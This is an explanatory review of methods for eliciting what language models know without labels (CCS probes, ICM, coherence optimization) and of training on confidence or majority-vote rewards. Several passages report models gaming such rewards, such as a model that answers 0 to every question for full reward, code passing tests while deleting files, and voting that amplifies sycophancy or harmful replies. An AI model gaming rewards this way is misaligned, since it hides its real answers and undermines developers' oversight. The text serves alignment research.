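The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes this. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, and 1 and 0 have none. The training therefore directly rewards certainty, whether or not the probe is right.

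The method worked fairly well on the models of the time. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put absurd answers before the questions, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the probe on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence about lying than it seems, because putting correct answers before the questions had a similar effect. The unusual format may have caused the drop in the model's accuracy.

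A simpler method that used neither loss did almost as well. Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences varied most. Classifying the questions by that direction gave 70.1% accuracy. They concluded that truth is often a salient feature, meaning one that accounts for much of the variation in the activations.

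### Any yes/no feature can reach the best score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not single out truth. The table illustrates why with two questions, "Are cats mammals?" and "Are sharks mammals?", and four probes that each track a different feature of the questions.

| What the probe tracks | Cats: p(Yes), p(No) | Sharks: p(Yes), p(No) | Total loss |
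|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the right answer is yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Whether the question mentions a fish | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Whether it mentions an animal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Whether it mentions a plant | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

In every pair, the probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both losses are zero. The same construction works for any number of questions. Let h be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0. A probe that tracks whether a question has an even number of letters would score as well as one that tracks the truth.

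A second theorem covers imperfect probes. If we replace p with 1 − p for both texts of any question, the probe's answer to that question flips but the loss stays the same. We can therefore turn any probe into one that gives any answers we like, at no cost. This is the relabelling argument applied one question at a time. (The original confidence loss slightly favours low probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues first made it symmetric.)

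The theorems show that such probes exist in theory, but not that training will find them. A real probe can use only what the activations contain, and the third step of CCS removes features like "mentions an animal" that give every question in the set the same answer. Only experiments can show which of the remaining features the probe picks up.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, using positive and negative film reviews. On the original reviews, CCS and PCA usually identified the sentiment. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. The PCA probes now sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their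 random starting weights.

Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so the next experiment used more natural text. Each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. A probe that only checked whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the final word would give the same result, so the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs as such.

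In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company, but it never stated her opinion about the text in question. Almost half the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on companies, although they were mostly right on other topics. This result is less secure than the others because the PCA probes mostly stayed accurate and because Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

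Probes trained with labels did well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. The methods without labels missed them because something else was more prominent.

Laurito and colleagues explain why prominence matters so much. Let X and Y be the activations of the two texts in a pair, measured along one direction. After the averages have gone, the variance of their difference is

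Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

The first two terms are large when the activations are far from zero, which allows a probe to be confident. The last term increases the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes a probe consistent. A low CCS loss therefore tends to go with high variance, which PCA maximizes directly. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

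"Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so its effect should cancel out. It still matters, probably because the model also represents combinations, such as "positive" together with "Banana", which differ within a pair. To remove these, Laurito and colleagues sort the pairs into clusters by what their two texts share and subtract the averages within each cluster. With random words added, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels.

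Simulated beliefs are a harder problem. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Many of these sets of beliefs are coherent, so more consistency rules would not exclude them. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the reply that there may be few enough truth-like features for people to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge, but they doubt that the number is that small.

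### Deciding which side means "true"

The CCS loss is the same when every answer is reversed, so even a probe that separates true from false perfectly does not show which side is true. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy on the test questions both ways and reported the higher one. The published accuracies of this "unsupervised" method therefore depend on labels, though only to choose which side to call true in each test.

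Deciding which side of a probe means "true" needs few labels. If the probe separates true from false on 70% of questions, a majority vote over 11 randomly chosen labelled questions will identify the right side about 92% of the time, and a vote over 25 will do so about 98%.

Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to decide, without labels, which side of a probe is the true one. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should give a false statement. The side where the probe puts the joint statement is then the false one. But Alice would also reject a joint statement if she disbelieved half of it, so if the probe tracks her beliefs, this test finds the side that Alice calls true.

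### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for coherent labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a model a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the labels with the highest score:

U = α × Σ ln P(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions).

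The sum is the mutual predictability, which is high if the model can guess each label from the others. Simple rules identify the contradictions, such as the rule that two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be right. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the program picks a claim, gives it the label that is most probable under the model given the current labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To help the search escape from a bad start, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

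The contradiction rules matter because the method could otherwise give every claim the same label, which makes the labels very easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, it did so almost every time on a task that compared pairs of chatbot responses, but rarely on TruthfulQA.

ICM has one advantage over CCS, which is that it can distinguish a labelling from its reverse. Take two claims from an example in the paper: "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Labelling both true and their opposites false creates no contradictions, but neither does the reverse, and the CCS loss would be the same for both. ICM scores the first labelling higher because the model has learned from human text how people use the word "harmless". The method uses no labels for the task, but it does use outside information from the model's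 training.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models fine-tuned on different labels, with the best CCS probe for comparison.

| Task | Fine-tuned on human or reference labels | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
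| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

For the helpfulness task, one person labeled each training comparison, while the test used the majority view of four people. The blog task is the closest to the intended use, because people scored only 60% on it. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's own human labels, but it was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another AI model assigned these scores, so they measure agreement with that model's standards.

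These results are much stronger than those of CCS, and they show that coherence can recover a great deal when a model already has the relevant concept. Wen and colleagues also built a task where it fails. They imagined a user who likes poems about the sun, so the right choice in each pair of poems was the one containing the word "sun". They told the model only to choose the better poem, and ICM did no better than chance.

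No amount of searching would have fixed this, because nothing in the poems or the model indicated what this user liked. The labels could still have been highly coherent as judgements of ordinary literary quality. Many preferences that matter for alignment are like this. For example, a hospital may want its chatbot never to mention a particular drug, and only the hospital can supply that information. Wen and colleagues likewise expect people to keep writing the principles and checking how a model interprets them.

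### A theoretical case for coherence

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set. With the sign reversed, this is the number of bits needed to describe the answers using the model's predictions, so more coherent answers have shorter descriptions. ICM uses a closely related quantity.

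In one of their examples, a model expects 30% of people to use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Everybody else has mustard or some other sauce on burgers and ketchup or some other sauce on fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. For burgers alone, mustard (35%) is more likely than mayonnaise (30%), and for fries alone, ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is more likely than mustard with ketchup (30% against 17.5%), so it is the most coherent pair of answers.

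The example also shows that the most coherent answers can be less accurate on average, even though they have the best chance of being entirely right. For a randomly chosen person, answering mayonnaise for both foods is right for each food 30% of the time, while mustard and ketchup are each right 35% of the time.

The main argument concerns a setting with some labels. Suppose we know the right answers to N randomly chosen questions, and a set of answers takes L bits to describe. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its accuracy on the labelled questions and on all questions is at most

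√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)].

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 15 percentage points for answers that take 20 bits to describe, and 32 points for answers that take 100 bits. This is a good reason to prefer coherent answers among those that fit the labels equally well. With no labels, N is zero and the formula gives no limit.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that a lower bound on accuracy, for unlucky draws of the labels, is highest when the model's prior (its initial probabilities) is as close as possible to the distribution that the right answers come from. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available prior because it has learned from so much text, but add that the best lower bound need not give the best results in practice. They conjecture that coherence works without labels for the task because the prior already contains the information labels would provide.

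One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model gives most such theories a low probability because they conflict with the text it learned from. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. The reply is convincing for fringe theories but much less so for mistakes common to most of the text, since a good model of that text would give them a high probability.

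In their small experiments, a one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly answered 100 school mathematics problems, using some of its earlier answers as examples. Over 40 rounds, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through. Part of the gap between the best and final rounds is luck, because the highest of 40 noisy results tends to overstate the model's accuracy. But some runs in early tests also collapsed, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to pushing coherence too far. They recommend stopping early, but knowing when to stop requires a way to measure accuracy.

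### Three stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that most test datasets are too easy for these methods because truth is usually the most salient feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested CCS, PCA and a method related to ICM that uses less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on easy questions that people can label in the hope that the training also works for hard ones. The easy task was judging which of two numbers is larger.

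The test of salience used pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt said that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The clustering method of Laurito and colleagues did not appreciably improve accuracy when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

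Another dataset contained real political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. This result is more worrying than the one with bananas and sheds, because nobody had added anything to the political statements.

In the test of balance, the methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. A company looking for sabotage would have mostly safe examples, so the researchers made 99% or 100% of the training examples safe. No method that learned from these examples achieved an AUROC above 0.75. One plausible reason CCS struggles is that if every "Yes" text in the training set is true, subtracting the average of the "Yes" texts can remove the signal of truth along with the word "Yes". But this can't be the whole explanation. On mathematics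 problems, CCS did badly when all the training solutions were right, as expected, but it did as well as usual or better when they were all wrong.

The last test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no objectively right answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. This share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of claim alike, and it approaches 100% if the scores for opinions stay close to the middle. Every method without labels for the task scored below 60%, although some were good at the mathematics. The mixture is artificial, and some methods may have distinguished the two sources of text instead of judging the claims.

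If anything, these results overstate how well the methods without labels work, because the researchers again used the test labels to choose which side of each probe meant "true".

### How far easy labels and ensembles helped

Easy-to-hard generalization produced the best result on the malicious commands. A probe trained only on comparing numbers reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and this method does not depend on the balance of the command data. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe reached only 0.67, less than the 0.75 that CCS achieved on the same model with balanced data. Easy labels can therefore help a lot, but nobody could have predicted from the number task alone which of the two models they would work for.

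Canavan and colleagues also tried ensembles, which combine the scores of 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some of them track the truth. One version weights the probes by how well they do on the easy task, and another by whether they agree with the rest of the ensemble. On the political statements, only ensembles of PCA probes matched factual accuracy better than political leaning. In a third approach, the researchers trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. None of these methods reliably did well across the three challenges. Weighting by agreement has a particular weakness, since most of the prominent features in a dataset may be unrelated to truth.

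### The labels that would settle it

A few trusted labels can rule out a rival feature if it disagrees with the truth on the labelled questions. A probe that tracks Alice's random opinions has about a one in a thousand chance of matching the right answers on ten labelled questions. The labels also show which side of the probe means "true".

Other explanations of what the probe tracks are harder to rule out. Suppose it tracks what a well-informed person would say, and that this differs from the truth on 1% of the questions people can label. Testers would need about 300 randomly chosen labels for a 95% chance of including even one disagreement. They could test this more efficiently with questions that most people get wrong but whose answers are known from another source, such as an experiment with a surprising result. Easy arithmetic would not help, because a well-informed person would get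 it right.

If developers can't label any questions of the relevant kind, they need evidence that truth is the most salient coherent feature in their data. They can test for this by rewording the prompts or adding distractions, such as a professor's opinion, and checking whether the answers change. If they do, the method is tracking something other than truth, but consistent answers rule out only the distractions the developers thought of. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure in real use could go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

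## What happens when confidence is the training reward

Developers can also train a model on its own confidence by rewarding the answers it is surest of or repeats most often. The model then gives those answers more often, whether or not they are right.

### Rewards with and without an answer key

Reinforcement learning makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. When developers have the right answers, a training program samples a group of responses to each question, often 8 to 16, and gives each a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. It then computes an advantage for each response,

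A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group),

and adjusts the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the program sets all the advantages to zero and the question has no effect. Even an answer key therefore can't directly correct a high-agreement error, because the group contains no right answer to reward.

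For questions without an answer key, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, catalogue ten rewards that a program can compute from the model alone. Three of them are:

- Majority vote: r = 1 if the response gives the most common answer in the group, and 0 otherwise.
- Low entropy: r = −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ), where T is the number of tokens in the response and H(pₜ) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for token t.
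- Self-certainty: r = (1/T) Σ D(U‖pₜ), where U gives every possible token the same probability and D is the KL divergence. It is zero if the model finds all tokens equally likely, and it grows as the probabilities become more concentrated.

None of these formulas contains the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 15, and a model answers 12 five times, 15 three times and 9 twice. A majority vote rewards the five 12s, even though an answer key would reward the three 15s.

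Both give the two 9s a reward of zero. *ETTRL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "lucky hit" and cites it as a reason why majority voting can work even when the majority is wrong. On a hard question, 10% of the responses might give the most common answer, which is wrong, while 5% are right and 85% are scattered over other wrong answers. The vote then gives that 85% the correct reward, which is zero.

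That percentage makes the vote look better than it is. If a share m of the group earns the reward, each of those responses gets an advantage of √((1 − m)/m), which is 1 when m is 50% and 3 when m is 10%. Training therefore reinforces each rewarded response most strongly when few responses agree. Liu and colleagues see this as a cause of early overconfidence, because the most common answer to an AIME problem often starts with less than 10% of the responses.

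### Sharpening what the model already prefers

He and colleagues work out what one ideal update with the majority-vote reward would do. If the most common answer has probability p, its new probability is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. The update multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. These numbers are the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

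Their sharpening theorem states that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1 geometrically, with its distance from 1 eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each update. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. The stated rate is for the ideal update. Real updates are smaller, and a probability that rises with every update could still level off below 1.

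A case with two possible answers and three votes shows where the direction comes from. If each sample is right with probability p, the vote is right when all three samples are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

At p = 0.6 this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so the vote is better than a single sample. At p = 0.4 it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the vote is worse. Suppose that after each round of training, the model is right exactly as often as the vote was:

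| Round | Starting at 0.6 | Starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.028 |

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a model on its own votes drives its probability of giving the right answer to 1 if that probability starts above 1/2, and to 0 if it starts below. A model that starts at exactly 1/2 would stay there, but any small departure grows. The result holds for any odd number of votes from three upwards. The proof follows the average update and leaves out the usual limits on how far training may move the model.

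Taking more votes makes the majority answer more predictable, but not necessarily more accurate. With 101 votes, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each vote has a 60% chance of being right, and about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) separates two sources of error. A small sample may miss the model's most common answer, which extra votes fix. The most common answer may also be wrong, which is generally impossible to detect without outside information. The paper's method makes smaller changes to the model when the vote is split, and it matched or beat the best earlier label-free method in 24 of 30 settings, but it still treats a decisive wrong majority as reliable.

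### Gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Then the model's accuracy fell while its majority-vote reward kept rising.

One study tried five label-free rewards and tuned four training settings for each. Performance eventually declined with nearly every combination, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The decline was gradual with majority vote and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. The two entropy rewards led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict and lowers the average entropy.

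When a model was trained with an entropy reward on one problem at a time, its most probable answer switched between right and wrong on only three of 25 problems. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already favoured.

When a model collapsed depended mostly on how well its confidence matched its accuracy at the start. The basic version of Llama 3.1 8B failed within 40 updates. A small Qwen model lasted until about update 200, while a version fine-tuned on worked solutions was still receiving mostly correct rewards at the end of the run. Smaller batches and more samples per question made the collapse happen earlier but left the ranking of models roughly the same.

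He et al. suggest using the timing of this collapse to choose models for ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from training with an answer key, and the test used about a fifth as much generated text as that training. They say the test needs no labels, but this is true only of the training step. Detecting collapse by their definition does require labels, because they define it as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate and measure accuracy against the right answers.

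### Why small datasets were safer

The model collapsed within 600 updates when it had 512 or more training problems, but not when it had 32 or 128. He and colleagues also trained a model on the 40 problems of one competition, and its accuracy on those problems and on a second competition rose and then held steady. They conclude that label-free rewards are safe for test-time training, in which a model adapts to a small set of questions it has to answer.

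The most surprising test used 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model still improved on other problems, but after 100 updates its majority answers to these 32 were all wrong, and its answers to each problem had become more consistent. "Safe" therefore means that the model keeps its general ability, not that its answers to those 32 problems can be relied on.

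He and colleagues think that a small dataset changes the model only locally. Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more precise explanation. Suppose each of N questions has two possible answers, + and −. The model's log-odds z for a question are the sum of a part specific to that question and a part shared by all of them, such as a general preference for one number. On average, the log-odds for question i then change at the rate

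(η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all questions),

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the shared part. With three votes, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the + answer. F is positive when p is above 1/2 and negative when it is below.

The first term makes each question's more likely answer even more likely, and it shrinks as N grows because each question appears in fewer updates. The second term doesn't shrink, because the shared part collects the votes on every question. If each answer is the more likely one on half the questions, the average of F starts at zero. But while p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, a small shared push makes the average move further in the same direction. With few questions, each one settles on its own answer before this push matters, but with many, the push has time to move them all to the same answer.

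Simulations confirmed a sharp threshold in the number of questions. In a small network, removing the shared part prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory's predictions from the network's initial state were right no more often than always predicting collapse. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) likewise traces the collapse to majority voting combined with shared weights, and proposes to stop the reward from directly changing the tokens of the final answer.

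### Answering zero to every question

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, show the end state of this training. They used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. When asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula. In both cases, it then gave 0 as its final answer.

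By that stage the model was answering 0 to every question, so its self-consistency was perfect, the entropy of its answers was zero, and every response earned the full reward. The model could still solve these two problems, but it no longer reported the solutions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had warned that a model could exploit majority voting in this way. They proposed rewarding chains of reasoning whose intermediate steps already point to the final answer, but that signal also comes from the model's own probabilities.

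Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting gave lasting gains only for models with extra mathematical training, and that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. A Llama model had failed at first, but it improved with majority voting after they trained it on more mathematical text and on worked solutions with verified answers. That model had therefore received outside information about what is right before the label-free training began.

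### Why wrong votes can still give good updates

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of majority voting. It starts from a result in earlier research, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer was right on 66.4% of test problems before majority-vote training and 85.2% after. The share could not have risen so much if training only strengthened the model's existing most common answer to each question.

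They attribute this to training on many questions at once. Each question contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the weights, and the program adds up the gradients from a whole batch before it updates the weights. In typical batches, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote on one question therefore has little effect unless the wrong votes on many questions push the weights the same way.

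To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared updates from majority votes with updates from the right answers on the same responses. They used the cosine between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Even two true-label updates from different sets of questions had a cosine of only 0.61 for Qwen3-4B-Base, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. A majority-vote update and a true-label update had a cosine of 0.60. After correcting for this noise, they estimated the cosine at 0.999, and the estimates for five models ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. (Sampling error can take an estimate slightly above 1.)

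In the first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong vote.

The arithmetic depends on whether the errors share a direction. When B gradients have a common component, their sum grows in proportion to B. When they are unrelated, they partly cancel and the sum grows only with √B. Suppose 30% of questions have wrong votes, each error is as large as a typical true-label gradient, and true-label gradients from different questions have an average cosine of 0.02, close to the measured value. By Wilson and colleagues' formula, the sideways error as a fraction of the true-label update is then:

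| Questions per update | Unrelated errors | Errors as aligned as the true gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

Larger batches remove unrelated errors but hardly reduce shared ones.

Wilson and colleagues confirmed this by corrupting true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they flipped a share of the rewards at random. In the other, they flipped about the same share by marking the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right. The table gives the estimated cosine with the true-label update.

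| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips weaken every question's signal equally, so they don't change the direction of the update. If a share ε of the rewards is flipped, a right response earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε. The difference is 1 − 2ε, so with 20% flipped the update is 60% as large and points the same way. The length rule instead pushes the model towards short responses on every question. At 30%, the update points slightly away from the true direction.

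Rahman and colleagues found partly similar results. For some questions, they replaced the right answer with the model's own most common wrong answer to that question. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, but Llama models got worse when 50% were replaced.

### Where true labels still did better

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates with each reward and tested it on 500 new mathematics problems. The accuracy of a single sampled answer rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority votes and by 26.2 points with true labels. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes, but to 84.5% with true labels. As the sharpening account predicts, majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give on the first attempt an answer that a vote would have found before training.

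Doubling the batch did not close the gap, so something other than noise within each update must have caused it. The errors of successive updates shared a slight common direction and built up a little faster than unrelated errors would. The gradient comparison also left out questions where the sampled responses were all right or all wrong. When the responses are all wrong but differ, an answer key has no effect, but a majority vote still rewards one of the wrong answers. The cosine of 0.999 therefore leaves out some of the vote's worst errors.

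These runs were far shorter than the ones where He and colleagues saw collapse, and the two results are compatible. Early in training, wrong votes on different questions may have little in common. Peize Ding's model shows how a shared direction can then grow from chance fluctuations. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every question.

For alignment, it matters whether a fault is specific to one question or shared by many. If a model confidently gives the wrong date for one battle, the error barely affects the overall update. But a sycophantic model has the same preference on every prompt, so majority votes would reward that preference each time. Wilson and colleagues expect their result to fail for widely shared misconceptions, but the shared rule they tested was about length, not flattery or harmful advice. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*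 (2026) gives more direct support, finding that majority-vote training strengthened whichever behavior was already dominant, whether refusals or harmful replies.

### Changing who votes

*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tries to make majority voting more reliable without adding labels. It holds a second vote after briefly training a copy of the model away from the responses it gives most often. It then chooses the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two votes, which is low if either share is low. For example, an answer that falls from 60% to 10% scores 0.17 and loses to one that rises from 30% to 40%, which scores 0.34. Qwen3-8B-Base trained with this method averaged 50.9% accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for ordinary majority voting, 47.1% for an entropy reward and 53.5% for true labels. The method would still reward a misconception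 that survives the brief retraining.

Yang and colleagues instead train two models at once and reward each for matching the other's majority answer. They prove that if the models give the right answer with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both end up right when p₁ + p₂ is above 1 and both end up wrong when it is below 1. With 0.9 and 0.2, the first model corrects the second. With 0.8 and 0.1, the second model leads the first to the wrong answer, although the first would have become reliably right if rewarded for matching its own majority answer.

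For all four language models tested, pairing models from different developers and rewording the questions for one of them gave higher average accuracy than majority voting. It also beat training with true labels by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points. In a longer comparison, training on a model's own votes collapsed late, and the paired models finished about 22 points ahead on a mathematics test. The benefit depends on the two models making different errors, as it does when one model judges another.

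Waiting too long to intervene can make an error permanent. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after the stage when a wrong consensus drives out correct answers. Once the model stops sampling the right answer, even rewards based on a perfect answer key cannot reinforce it. Attempts to prevent this include giving less weight to doubtful votes, starting with easier questions and checking answers with external tools.

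### Checks outside the model

Many questions are hard to answer but easy to check, and He and colleagues consider such checks the most promising replacement for confidence as a reward. A program can run generated code against tests, a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof, and a calculator can check a proposed integral at a few sample points. Another approach rewards a model when its reasoning helps it predict the next words in ordinary text. The results of these checks don't depend on how confident the model is.

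He and colleagues tried a partial version of this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution, then judged whether it was correct in response to a separate prompt. This worked much better than an entropy reward. Around update 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model found solutions that it wrongly approved, but they recovered while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B went from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. The untuned version improved with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt.

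The reward could still be wrong because the model checked its own work. It was more informative than confidence because the puzzle states its target and checking the sum takes only simple arithmetic. A model judging its own essay would have neither advantage.

Even a reliable checker covers only what somebody has specified. The conjectures with missing conditions were one example, and a program can also pass every test while deleting files no test examines. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks by software agents may have several good outcomes, so no exact check exists. Developers then use written criteria, models trained on human judgements, or observed results, any of which can reward the wrong behaviour if it doesn't match what people want.

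## How to tie a confidence measure to an external target

Developers can use outside checks to test a confidence score as well as to replace it as a reward. The easiest checks to run don't require knowing the right answers, only rules that all right answers satisfy. These checks can prove that a model is wrong somewhere, but not that it is right.

### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes in tasks where nobody could grade the answers. A chess engine gave opposite valuations to two equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would sometimes get worse over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record.

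A model's contradictions put limits on its error rate. Suppose we ask a model about 100 claims and, separately, about the negation of each, and it contradicts itself on 30 pairs. Exactly one answer is wrong in each of those pairs, and the answers in each of the other 70 are either both right or both wrong. Between 30 and 170 of the 200 answers are therefore wrong, an error rate between 15% and 85%. A model that never contradicts itself could have any error rate from 0% to 100%. For example, a chess engine that always overvalues its queen by the same amount would pass every check that it evaluates equivalent boards consistently.

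People supply the rules, so the rules are themselves a small external target. Some are uncontroversial, such as the rule that a sporting record can't get worse over time. The bail example, however, relies on a value judgement that a longer criminal record should never make release more likely.

### Judges that can't all be right

The same logic applies to models that grade other models. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a program that uses only the judges' grades. It checks, for every possible make-up of the hidden answer key, whether all the judges could meet a required accuracy. If no answer key allows this, at least one judge falls short, and the program raises an alarm.

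The worked example uses 25 pairs of chatbot responses from the MT-Bench benchmark. For each pair, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's own researchers decided whether response A or response B was better, or whether the two were tied.

| Judge | A better | B better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Researchers | 4 | 18 | 3 |

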